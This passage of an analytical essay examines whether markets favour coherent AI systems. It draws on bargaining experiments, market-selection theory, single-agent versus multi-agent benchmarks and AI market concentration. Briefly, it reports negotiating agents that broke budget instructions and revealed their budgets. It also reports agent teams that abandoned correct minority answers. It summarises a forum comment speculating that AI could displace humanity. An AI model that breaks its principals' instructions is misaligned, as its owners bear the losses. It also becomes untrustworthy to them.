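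The nearest experimental evidence comes from pricing. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Language models earned more than standard learning algorithms, in some set-ups by repeatedly undercutting the algorithms while they were still experimenting with prices. Algorithms that learned only from their own profits needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near the competitive price. The models' advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. So AI systems can find and exploit a weakness quickly, but the weakness here was slow learning, and better information removed it without changing the algorithms' goals.

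### Stronger and weaker bargainers

AI agents do lose money when they bargain with each other in experiments, but most of these losses have little to do with coherence. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and houses. Compared with deals in which the strong model DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, a weaker model selling to DeepSeek-R1 earned 9.5% less on average, and a weaker model buying from it paid up to about 2% more. An agent that gives way too early loses money like this even if its preferences are consistent.

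Some agents broke their instructions, which is a different failure from incoherence. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases, against 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Several models told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price. Buyers with more money also won smaller discounts, although all were told to get the lowest possible price. The gap between the extremes was nearly nine percentage points. This comes closest to incoherence, since spare money shouldn't affect a fair price. But part of the gap must be mechanical, because a buyer with a small budget can only complete a deal if the discount is large.

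The largest of these studies, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), covers 9,840 negotiations between a buyer who knows the likely demand for a product and a seller who doesn't. The weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle class in 0.6%, and the providers' best models in none. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for the weak models. Like the rule against returning to old suppliers, this check prevents a loss without changing the agent's preferences.

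How the two sides divided the gains depended on other factors. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable but kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to models from other providers. A consistent habit of settling for little can cost an owner more than an occasional cycle in the system's preferences, and no test of coherence would detect it. The owner may be able to change the habit with a sentence in the prompt, though, since 90% of the variation that the experiment produced in the split came from how patient the prompt told each agent to be.

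Bargaining can also fail because nobody plans beyond the next offer. In a car sale from *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), the buyer offers a 15% down payment if the seller pays $7,000 for the buyer's old car, and the seller offers free accessories but only $5,000 for the car. Each offer makes sense on its own, but the agents never work towards a package. Having them write a trade plan before each offer brought no clear gain. The same kind of failure could happen inside a composite whose parts negotiate with each other.

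Coherence hardly matters at the lowest level of ability. In *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026), 20 models competed as retailers, and one earned nothing because it never submitted a valid bid.

Selection also depends on whether the losers notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week, each with a budget of $100. The company ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, it secretly gave some people Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

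The individual deals suggest that Haiku 4.5 did worse than Opus because of ordinary bargaining skill rather than incoherence, even though Haiku also had the most cycles in Buchanan and Foster's test. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and let several bidders push the price to $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and accepted $35.

The employees didn't notice. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results Opus got and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in three. If people overlook a gap of a fifth of the median price, they will hardly notice a few dollars lost to a preference cycle. A firm with thousands of purchases to compare would have a better chance of noticing such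 losses.

### How fast markets remove the losers

Losers might run out of money and disappear even if nobody notices their losses. Economists call this the market selection hypothesis, the idea that markets move wealth from people who decide badly to people who decide well, until only the second group matters. In the 1950s Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman used versions of it to defend the assumption that firms behave as if they maximised profit. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys what later theorists could prove, mostly about investors.

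Sandroni showed in 2000, and Blume and Easley more generally in 2006, that investors with wrong beliefs lose their wealth in the long run under four conditions. Markets must be complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. All investors must be equally patient, and at least one must have correct beliefs. The economy's total resources must stay within fixed bounds. Investors then sell their claims on events they consider too unlikely, so those with wrong beliefs end up with few claims on the events that happen.

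A simple case gives the speed. Two traders bet repeatedly on a fair coin, and each divides all its wealth between heads and tails in proportion to its beliefs. One knows the coin is fair. The other thinks heads has a 60% chance. Each head multiplies the ratio of the first trader's wealth to the second's by 0.5/0.6, and each tail multiplies it by 0.5/0.4. The log of the ratio therefore rises on average by

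s = ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020 per bet.

With the earlier formula, T = 4.39/s, this gives the time in which the correct trader goes from 10% of the wealth to 90%:

| Wrong trader's belief in heads | s per bet | Bets needed | At one bet per quarter | At 100 bets per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.005 | 874 | 219 years | 2.2 years |
| 60% | 0.020 | 215 | 54 years | 6 months |
| 70% | 0.087 | 50 | 13 years | 7 weeks |

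Halving the error makes selection about four times slower, so markets remove small mistakes very slowly unless people bet on them often. This helps to explain why two studies of financial markets reach different conclusions. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, models investors who can be wrong about only the average growth rate of the economy, and finds that the market eliminates those who are wrong excessively slowly. Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden (2013), in *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy*, give investors many assets to be wrong about. In their model, an investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years. Relative to rational investors, that would be an s of roughly 0.12 per year, or 0.03 per quarter.

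The coin traders stake everything on every bet, while a purchasing service risks a tiny part of the factory's money on each order, so its s per deal would be correspondingly smaller. AI agents may make thousands of deals a quarter, but that would not necessarily put them in the fast column of the table.

Investors with wrong beliefs can also survive indefinitely. De Long and colleagues argued in 1991 that overconfident traders could come to dominate a market, though they assumed that trading did not affect prices, so nobody could profit by trading against the overconfident. When markets are incomplete, optimists can push asset prices so high that rational investors choose to save less, and the rational investors' share of wealth shrinks toward zero. In Yan's model, survival also depends on patience and attitude to risk, and small differences in these two traits can outweigh a mistaken belief.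 In the coin example, if the correct trader spends 1% more of its wealth each round than the trader who puts the chance at 55%, it falls behind, because its more accurate belief earns it only 0.5% a round. In *Long-run Heterogeneity in an Exchange Economy with Fixed-Mix Traders*, Bottazzi, Dindo and Giachini (2016) find that investors with different beliefs typically coexist indefinitely when they keep fixed proportions of their money in each asset.

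Financial theory offers little support for the idea that markets reward coherence as such. In the models of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley, investors with wrong beliefs maximise expected utility and are just as coherent as the others, but they lose because they are mistaken about the world. In an earlier model from 1992, in which traders follow fixed rules for saving and investing, Blume and Easley found that a rational trader can lose everything to one whose rule is inconsistent with rationality, if that rule makes wealth grow faster.

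Selection in real markets can also be slower than in the models. *Learning fast or slow*, a study of day traders in Taiwan, found that as a group they lost money after fees in each of 15 years. Poor results drove some out, but many kept trading after long periods of losses. People with other income can afford to continue at a loss, and so can a purchasing service if its factory makes money selling machines.

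## Whether unified systems do better than composites at paid work

If AI systems lose little to money pumps, competition has to favour coherence mainly through ordinary work, where coherent systems would need to deliver better results or charge less. The most direct test would compare the coherence of commercial products with their sales. The available experiments test this less directly, by giving the same job to a single agent and to a team of agents.

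The number of agents is only a rough measure of coherence. Chawla and colleagues found that a single model can behave as if it had several rankings of its options. But the agents in a team usually work towards the same result, and many teams have a lead agent that makes most of the decisions, which puts those teams between a composite and a unified system.

### What a composite gains and loses

The factory's purchasing service can query ten suppliers at once and use a model trained for bargaining as its negotiator. Its checker judges orders it didn't help write. But each part has only the information the others pass to it. If the planner's message leaves out that a machine runs hot, the negotiator may agree to a cheaper bolt that fails in the heat.

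Suppose an order takes four steps and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. A single agent then gets 0.95⁴, or 81%, of orders right. Splitting the steps among four agents adds three handovers. If each handover loses an essential detail 2% of the time, the share of correct orders falls to 77%. Adding a checker that catches half of the faulty orders and has them corrected raises that share to 88%.

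Let the single agent cost $1 per order, the composite $3, and a faulty order F dollars. The expected cost of an order is then

single agent: 1 + 0.185F
composite: 3 + 0.117F

so the composite is cheaper once a faulty order costs more than about $29. Without the checker it would never be cheaper. However, the single agent might also check its own orders. If it caught half of its errors for an extra 50 cents, its expected cost would be 1.50 + 0.093F, which beats the composite at any F. In this example, the composite needs a checker that catches clearly more than the single agent would catch by itself.

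Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a general argument that handovers can only lose information. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that a team writes from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Whoever holds C could write the same messages and then decide exactly as the team would, so the best possible use of C is at least as good as the best possible use of M. The argument has two limits. Real models overlook things in long contexts, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. It also assumes that the messages contain nothing from outside C, which is false when ten search agents each bring back a different supplier's prices.

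The best-known catalogue of failures in multi-agent teams is Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Its dataset has more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that about 42% of the failures came from poor specification, such as unclear roles, and about 37% from misalignment between agents, such as conflicting assumptions. Most of the rest came from faulty checking or from stopping at the wrong time. Cemri and colleagues found that simple prompt changes did not fix these problems.

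Checks can also fail because agents give in to one another. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed runs in which agents discussed a problem over several rounds. Poor correction and poor group decisions explained more of the failures than isolated mistakes in the first round did. Many failures appeared only after the agents saw each other's answers, and some groups dropped a correct answer that a minority had given.

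### Single agents and teams on equal budgets

Teams usually use more computing power than single agents, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount. Tran and Kiela set the same limit on reasoning tokens for both, and tested four models and five team designs on questions that require several linked facts. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct, and the teams averaged 33.3% to 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the best team 42.3%. A team did clearly better in one test where the researchers replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones.

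Those questions needed no tools or contact with the outside world. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, studied work closer to what companies sell. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design with matched computing budgets, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their "independent" teams, agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. "Centralised" teams have an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work, "decentralised" teams debate, and "hybrid" teams do both. The percentages below are relative to the single agent's score.

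| Job | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 0.318 | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 0.629 | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 0.522 | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
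| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Teams of agents did 0.3% worse than single agents on average across all jobs and team designs, but the standard deviation was 37.5%. Teams did well when the work could be split into mostly independent parts. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while others studied company filings and operations. Single agents did better when each step depended on the last. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and made the wall in three turns. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

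Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of a job's tasks. The rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and job they checked in software repair and command-line work. However, after allowing for the similarity of results within each benchmark, they treat the rule's term in their statistical model as a directional pattern rather than a confirmed effect. Office tasks also break the rule, since teams of debating agents gained 6% there even though single agents already scored 63%.

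### When the team may cost more

Customers compare systems on price and results, and have no reason to compare them at equal token use. Anthropic sells a research feature in which a lead agent sends out several searchers. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*, a summary of Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), says this team of agents beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research tasks. It also says that token use explained 80% of the variation in performance, and that the team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The result therefore shows that a team can use a large token budget to produce better research, but it is weak evidence about which design does better on the same budget.

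In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build whole programs, either alone or with permission to start subagents. They scored each program by the share of hidden tests it passed. The table divides the extra cost of allowing subagents by the gain in score, with all costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's list prices.

| Programs and model | Extra cost | Extra score (points) | Cost per extra point |
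|---|---|---|---|
| Random programs, GPT-5.6 Sol | $12.63 | 1.2 | $10.53 |
| Random programs, GPT-6.1 Sol | $8.80 | 4.7 | $1.87 |
| Hard programs, GPT-5.6 Sol | $16.47 | 8.8 | $1.87 |
| Hard programs, GPT-6.1 Sol | $12.25 | 2.8 | $4.38 |
| Hard programs, GPT-5.6 Sol, no team but told to test first | $3.00 | 6.7 | $0.45 |

The last row shows the single agent that checks its own work. One added instruction, to try out the original program thoroughly before writing a copy, achieved about three-quarters of the team's gain for less than a fifth of the extra cost. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol worked longer before stopping even without the instruction, which is probably why subagents added less on hard programs.

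The figures for random programs are less reliable. Two runs of the same set-up on the same program differed by about 7 points on average, and one program accounts for 2.5 of the 4.7 points that teams gained with GPT-6.1 Sol. Still, $10.53 per point is cheap for a firm whose software is worth thousands of dollars. A team that costs three times as much for a slightly better program could therefore win such firms as customers, but lose customers who want a cheap, adequate one.

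Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, used all 200 programs in one of the same benchmarks. They also found that teams score higher than lone agents, at three to seven times the cost. Their gains were largest on easy programs, whereas Lyu and colleagues found the largest gains on hard ones. This is possibly because Samway and colleagues set their models to medium reasoning effort and Lyu and colleagues set theirs to very high. At medium effort, a lone agent may have left more undone on easy programs.

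A composite can also be the cheaper product. In *Delegent* (2026), an expensive model handed part of its work to a small one and solved at least as many coding tasks as it did alone. On one set, the cost per task fell from $2.11 to about $0.80, including the small model's fee. The pair answered 663 of 694 search questions correctly, the same number as the expensive model alone. Samway and colleagues found that cheap agents help when they explore the program to be copied and report to a strong lead, but lower the score when they write the code. In Lyu and colleagues' test, cheap subagents also made the random programs worse and slightly more expensive.

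Letting agents communicate more does not seem to help either. When Samway and colleagues let their agents message each other during the work, scores stayed the same or fell. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose beyond that as coordination took up more of the work.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

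Better models do not always make large teams pointless, though these results might suggest that they will. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents running on one of OpenAI's newest models took 88 hours to find the company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, as Metz reported in *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*.

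The agents wrote roughly 130 billion tokens and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. On average, each agent wrote about 13 million tokens and sent roughly three messages an hour, or one for every 48,000 tokens. At the same pace, a single agent would have needed a century to write as much as all of them did.

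Kim and colleagues concluded that beyond three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little to reason well. OpenAI avoided this limit by increasing the budget along with the number of agents. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* puts the computing bill in the millions of dollars. The approach also suits proofs because a computer can check them, so thousands of failed attempts waste money but do not spoil the result. Another model turned the finished argument into a computer-checked proof in 17 hours.

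Nobody gave the same number of tokens to a smaller team, so the case is not a controlled comparison. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with an AI model, had solved three closely related problems in about a month. OpenAI's researchers also passed key ideas from one group of agents to another, so the agents did not coordinate entirely by themselves. Better models may therefore make teams less useful for jobs that a single agent can now finish, but also allow teams to finish jobs too large for any single agent to complete in a useful time.

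### Whether errors become more consistent

If more capable models became more consistent without any outside pressure, coherence could spread simply because customers want capable models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a version of this idea. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, which is the error of the model's typical answer, and variance, which is the scatter around that answer. Error-incoherence is the share due to scatter:

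error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0. A model whose mistakes are all scatter scores 1.

Error-incoherence, the share of error that is scattered rather than consistent, rose with the length of the reasoning in every setting measured, including science questions and software repair. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because the longer half of the answers to each question was much more incoherent than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

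Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from scatter, can rise even when models improve. Suppose a small model's error is 0.40, with 0.20 from scatter, and a larger model's is 0.20, with 0.14 from scatter. Error-incoherence rises from 50% to 70%, although the larger model's answers are more accurate and less scattered. Customers pay for fewer errors and have no reason to prefer errors that are consistent with each other. The measure also doesn't cover preferences across tasks, and the models tested are from 2025 and well behind current ones.

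Still, the study counts against the idea that more capable systems are automatically more consistent on long and difficult work. Averaging several attempts at the same question did make answers more consistent, with variance falling in proportion to the number of attempts. A group of copies that vote is a simple composite, so here adding agents made the system more consistent. Hägele and colleagues note that this is often impractical once an agent acts in the world, because it cannot take back a step and try again. For example, a purchasing service could have its copies vote before placing an order, but a later vote could not undo the order once the supplier had shipped it.

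### The dispute over strong coherence

Some writers doubt that capable systems tend towards a single goal. DragonGod's LessWrong post *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) defines a strongly coherent system as one that chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of a single fixed utility function. DragonGod argues that no known animal is strongly coherent. Evolution favoured play and friendship because they helped mammals to survive and reproduce, yet mammals now value them for their own sake. Drawing on an account of learning called shard theory, DragonGod describes values as situation-dependent influences on decisions, which rewards strengthen or weaken. On this view, training would produce many such influences and no fixed final goal. DragonGod labelled the post low-confidence speculation and asked for experiments on which environments select for coherence.

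One reply defended strong coherence by pointing to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that wins at Go without pursuing any other goal. The commenter argued that humans are inconsistent because they are the first species able to build machines, and building a more coherent successor is quicker than evolving into one. The commenter guessed that less coherent AI might take 20 to 40 years to displace humanity through the economy, but that about five years into that process someone would work out how to build a strongly coherent agent.

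Another commenter took a middle position, expecting agents to resolve conflicts among the things they care about most without becoming maximisers of one function everywhere. A third commenter objected that inconsistent agents might build a coherent one even if they never became coherent themselves. DragonGod answered that nobody knows how to design a competent agent of this kind, because people obtain capable systems only through search-like processes such as training. The third commenter replied that a designer can always put a mind inside a loop that scores plans and picks the best, though the result may be inefficient at first.

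Hägele and colleagues support DragonGod's side by arguing that only a tiny fraction of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimising one fixed objective, so nobody should expect such behaviour without considerable effort. But the same is true of writing working software, which developers have trained models to do. The argument shows that strong coherence needs a cause, but not whether developers or customers will supply one.

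Much of the disagreement arises because DragonGod and the replies address different questions. The replies make a good case that someone could build a strongly coherent agent, but that does not refute DragonGod's claim that ordinary training and selection do not tend to produce one. DragonGod's question matters more for competition among products, and the answer depends on whether strong coherence helps a product sell.

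### Coordination and lasting goals

Coordination seems to improve performance on a task. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose agents never compared their work succeeded 37% of the time, while the other three team designs reached 45% to 48%, about the same as a single agent's 47%. Contradictory statements made up a median of 2.3% of the text in successful runs and 8.1% in failed ones. Difficult tasks may cause both contradictions and failures, so the contradiction rates are weaker evidence than the success rates.

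Unified systems have no general advantage over composites at paid work. In web research, office tasks and software repair, the best team of agents scored within 10% of a single agent, either above or below. If, purely for illustration, an advantage in results produced an equal advantage in quarterly growth, a 5% advantage would give an s of about 0.05, and unified systems would need about 22 years to go from 10% of the market to 90%. With the advantage they have in Minecraft planning, they would need a little over two years. With the advantage composites have in financial analysis, composites would make the same gain in under two years. Selection of this kind would favor different designs for different jobs rather than drive composites out of the whole market. A single product can also offer both designs, since a Codex or Claude Code user can turn on subagents with one sentence.

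None of these experiments rewarded a goal that outlasts the job, and one result suggests that continuity can slow progress. Lyu and colleagues had single agents work on three hard programs for many hours. They then compared agents that kept their whole conversation with agents that restarted with an empty one every three hours, using the same code. The fresh agents made faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons, though most of the final scores were close. In one case, the agent that kept its conversation spent its first hour on the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed no more tests. The fresh agents read the same notes, tested the program more widely, and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

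Some customers do need consistency over longer periods. The factory may want its purchasing service to put the same price on a day's delay in December as in March. But it could get this from a written policy that every new session reads, without any part of the service keeping its own goal all year.

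## Few developers and concentrated markets

The estimate of about 22 years for unified systems with a 5% quarterly advantage assumes steady growth. That assumption is reasonable when thousands of sellers compete, because their good and bad luck averages out. But only a handful of companies develop frontier models, those at or near the highest current capability. With so few competitors, customers have fewer designs to choose from, and luck has more influence on which design wins.

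### Less variety and more luck

Customers can choose only among the designs on sale, and a market with few developers is less likely to include any particular design. If one developer in 20 would build a system with a unified goal, the chance that at least one does so is 99.4% among 100 developers but only 23% among five. The highest coherence score also tends to be lower in a smaller group. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of five is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 is 2.5 above it. Even if every customer switched to the most coherent product, average coherence would therefore rise less than half as much with five developers as with 100.

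Biologists use the word drift for change that comes from chance. Population genetics has a standard formula for the probability that one variant among N equal competitors eventually replaces all the others:

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

As s approaches 0, P approaches 1/N, since competitors without any advantage are equally likely to be the last one left.

| Advantage s per period | Chance of taking over, N = 5 | Chance of taking over, N = 100 |
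|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 16% | about 1 in 200,000 |
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 24% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 63% |

Among 100 competitors, an advantage of s = 0.05 makes a variant more than nine times as likely to take over as it would be with no advantage. Among five, the same advantage adds only four percentage points to its chance. A variant that is 5% worse than its rivals still has a fair chance of taking over in the group of five, but almost none in the group of 100. As a rule of thumb, selection outweighs chance when s is well above 1/N, where N is the number of competitors. For five competitors 1/N is 0.2, and for 100 it is 0.01.

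Part of the contrast comes from the starting position, because one competitor in five already has a fifth of the market. If 20 of the 100 competitors start with the trait, it takes over with a probability of 86%, compared with 24% when one of five starts with it. Chance can also spread a variant quickly in a small group. When a variant with no advantage takes over a group of five, it needs roughly nine periods, whereas a variant growing steadily at s = 0.05 would need 72 periods to go from 20% to 90%.

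The formula describes organisms, and AI developers differ from them. It assumes that the whole group is replaced each period by copies of its current members, chosen partly at random. (If competitors replace one another one at a time, the chances at s = 0.05 are 22% and 4.9%.) Developers stay in business for years, so a period would have to be much longer than a quarter. They also differ in size, and a company with thousands of customers won't lose its position because a few of them happen to leave. Luck matters when it affects a whole company, as a failed training run does. Developers can also revive a design that a rival abandoned, which is impossible for a gene that has died out, or sell a unified system and a composite side by side. The percentages therefore don't forecast outcomes for AI, but they show how easily a modest advantage can lose when there are few competitors.

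Luck can also look like merit in hindsight, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral control. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Alchian concluded that a firm's long success proves nothing about its quality unless one knows how many firms started.

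### How concentrated the market is

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures market concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and five firms with equal shares score 5 × 20² = 2,000. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so a market split equally among five developers would qualify.

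Venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures' report on business AI spending, *2026* (2026), estimates how companies divide their spending on model APIs, which let their software call a model.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |
| Index, three named firms only | 2,770 | 4,067 |

The other firms would add at most 144 points to the index in 2025 and 25 in 2026. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. That number fell from about 3.6 to 2.5.

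Even in a market this concentrated, about 19 percentage points of share moved between sellers in one year. Google lost 12 and the smaller sellers lost 7, while Anthropic gained 15 and OpenAI 4. Anthropic's gain corresponds to an s of about 0.15 per quarter relative to all its rivals combined. However, this is the growth advantage of a company that happened to win, and it does not show which trait of its models, if any, customers were paying for.

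Such advantages can also reverse. According to Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI's share fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, which gives an s of about −0.18 per quarter. Over the following year, s was about +0.05 by the newer estimates. The two reports may not measure exactly the same thing, but the change of sign matters more here than the exact values. If a trait's advantage reversed as often, share could move quickly every year without the trait ever taking over.

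Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its ranking needs checking against another source. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, an earlier survey by another venture-capital firm, a16z, puts OpenAI first with about 56% of spending. But a16z invests in OpenAI, and its survey covered 100 executives of large companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Each firm therefore ranked a company it invests in first. Both surveys still show a concentrated market, because a 56% share alone adds 3,136 to the index.

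The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has no stake in either company. Its report *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) describes the market for models as highly oligopolistic but contested. The number of language model developers rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number whose models offered the best performance at their price rose from two to eight, though each usually kept that position for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

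This supports the view that the market is both highly concentrated and fast-moving, but it can't show which survey is right. The OECD gives no market shares for models and notes that such data are hard to obtain. The figure of 4,067 is therefore best read as one investor's estimate of the market's concentration, which is very probably well above 1,800.

### What keeps losing developers in business

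Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter modelled market selection among firms in 1982. As Blume and Easley summarise it, firms in the model grow by reinvesting their earnings, so the most profitable firms eventually dominate. The result relies on fixed prices and on every firm having access to the same technology. Nelson and Winter warned that the most profitable way of running a firm may change as the market changes.

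Frontier developers don't depend on reinvested earnings in this way. Google belongs to Alphabet, which can pay for models out of its advertising revenue. A developer can also lose API share without losing income. Menlo estimates that business spending on AI in use grew 5.4 times in a year. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API revenue more than doubled even though its share fell by more than half.

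Developers without a wealthy parent company can draw on investors and alliances with cloud companies. The OECD also notes that firms which own data centres, models and everyday software can favour their own models and bundle them with other products. A bundled model may keep its users even if a rival's model is more coherent. The OECD warns that countries without domestic AI may become dependent on foreign suppliers, so a government might support a national developer that customers would have abandoned.

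Blume and Easley explain that if outside investors judge firms correctly and markets work well, investors never fund bad firms, and selection is immediate. If some investors judge wrongly, bad firms last for as long as those investors have money to put in. Whether a design survives then depends on how fast markets remove its backers, and the earlier examples of mistaken investors suggest this can take decades.

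Debt makes it harder for a developer to wait, because lenders expect payment on a fixed date. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reports that hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought that share prices depended heavily on AI companies delivering the expected profits. Major share indices had fallen by 4% to 6% in three months. ANI's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks* puts borrowing across the AI sector at about $450 billion by early September, more than double the total for all of 2025.

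Money is still available for most purposes, but some lenders have become more careful. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* describes private credit funds becoming more selective about the AI projects they finance. It also mentions a $32 billion debt deal by SpaceX to pay for access to chips, and Nvidia's practice of backing the obligations of other companies in its supply chain. For now, developers' financial cushions seem to outweigh the pressure on them, though much of that money is borrowed and could disappear quickly.

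Even a wave of failures might not select for coherence. The Bank warned that trouble at one firm can worsen borrowing terms for similar projects. Lenders stop financing data centres because of debts and expected revenue, and may know nothing about how consistently each developer's models behave. If failures are unrelated to coherence, they add nothing to the selection term of the Price equation, but they would still reduce the number of developers, which increases the effect of drift.

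### How strongly ordinary markets select

Economists have long disagreed about how well a firm must perform to survive in a market. Alchian stressed that it only has to do better than its actual competitors. If every frontier developer sold composites with conflicting parts, none of them would lose customers to a coherent system. Stephen Enke replied in 1951 that in actively competitive industries, unlike isolated monopolies, only firms close to the best possible performance would survive in the long run.

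Both views imply that better firms should grow faster than worse ones. A common way to write this is

change in firm i's share = f(π_i − π̄) × firm i's share,

where π_i is the firm's productivity, π̄ is the industry average, and f rises with the difference. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, tested the prediction on 36,144 manufacturing firms in four countries, with data from 2000 to 2007. Much like the Price equation, their method separates productivity growth due to shifts in share between firms (measured by employees) from improvement within firms. They then estimated how much of the difference in sales growth between firms productivity could explain.

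| Country | Part of productivity growth due to shifts between firms, median industry | Part of the variation in sales growth that productivity explains, median industry |
|---|---|---|
| France | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | −1% | 18% |
| United Kingdom | 6% | 14% |
| United States | 9% | 15% |

A negative figure means that workers moved on balance towards less productive firms. In the median industry of every country, nearly all the productivity growth came from firms improving themselves. A lack of variation between firms can't explain this, because in a typical British industry, a firm one standard deviation above the average produced more than three times as much per worker as a firm one standard deviation below it.

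The results varied widely between industries, with no clear pattern. In computers and electronics, shifts between firms accounted for 51% of productivity growth in Britain, about 30% in France and the US, and −3% in Germany. In textiles, they accounted for 57% in France, but their contribution was negative in the other three countries. Selection therefore isn't reliably stronger in fast-moving, high-technology industries than in old ones.

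The timing of the growth is even less favourable to steady selection. In the median industry, a firm that became permanently 10% more productive would sell about 2% more in the first year, with almost no further growth relative to other firms afterwards. Dosi and colleagues found that changes in productivity, rather than lasting differences in its level, explained nearly all the effect. The formula T = 4.39/s assumes that an advantage raises growth in every period. If coherence worked like productivity in manufacturing, a more coherent product would gain some customers once, and then its share would stop rising.

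Dosi and colleagues probably underestimate selection in one respect. They had no prices for individual firms, so they adjusted the value of output with industry-wide price indices. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, studied industries where they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. Producers that make more per unit of input tend to charge less, so revenue-based measures understate their productivity. Producers with strong demand, such as those with loyal customers, can charge more, which makes them look more efficient than they are. Foster and colleagues found that earlier studies had confused productivity with demand and so understated how much each affects survival.

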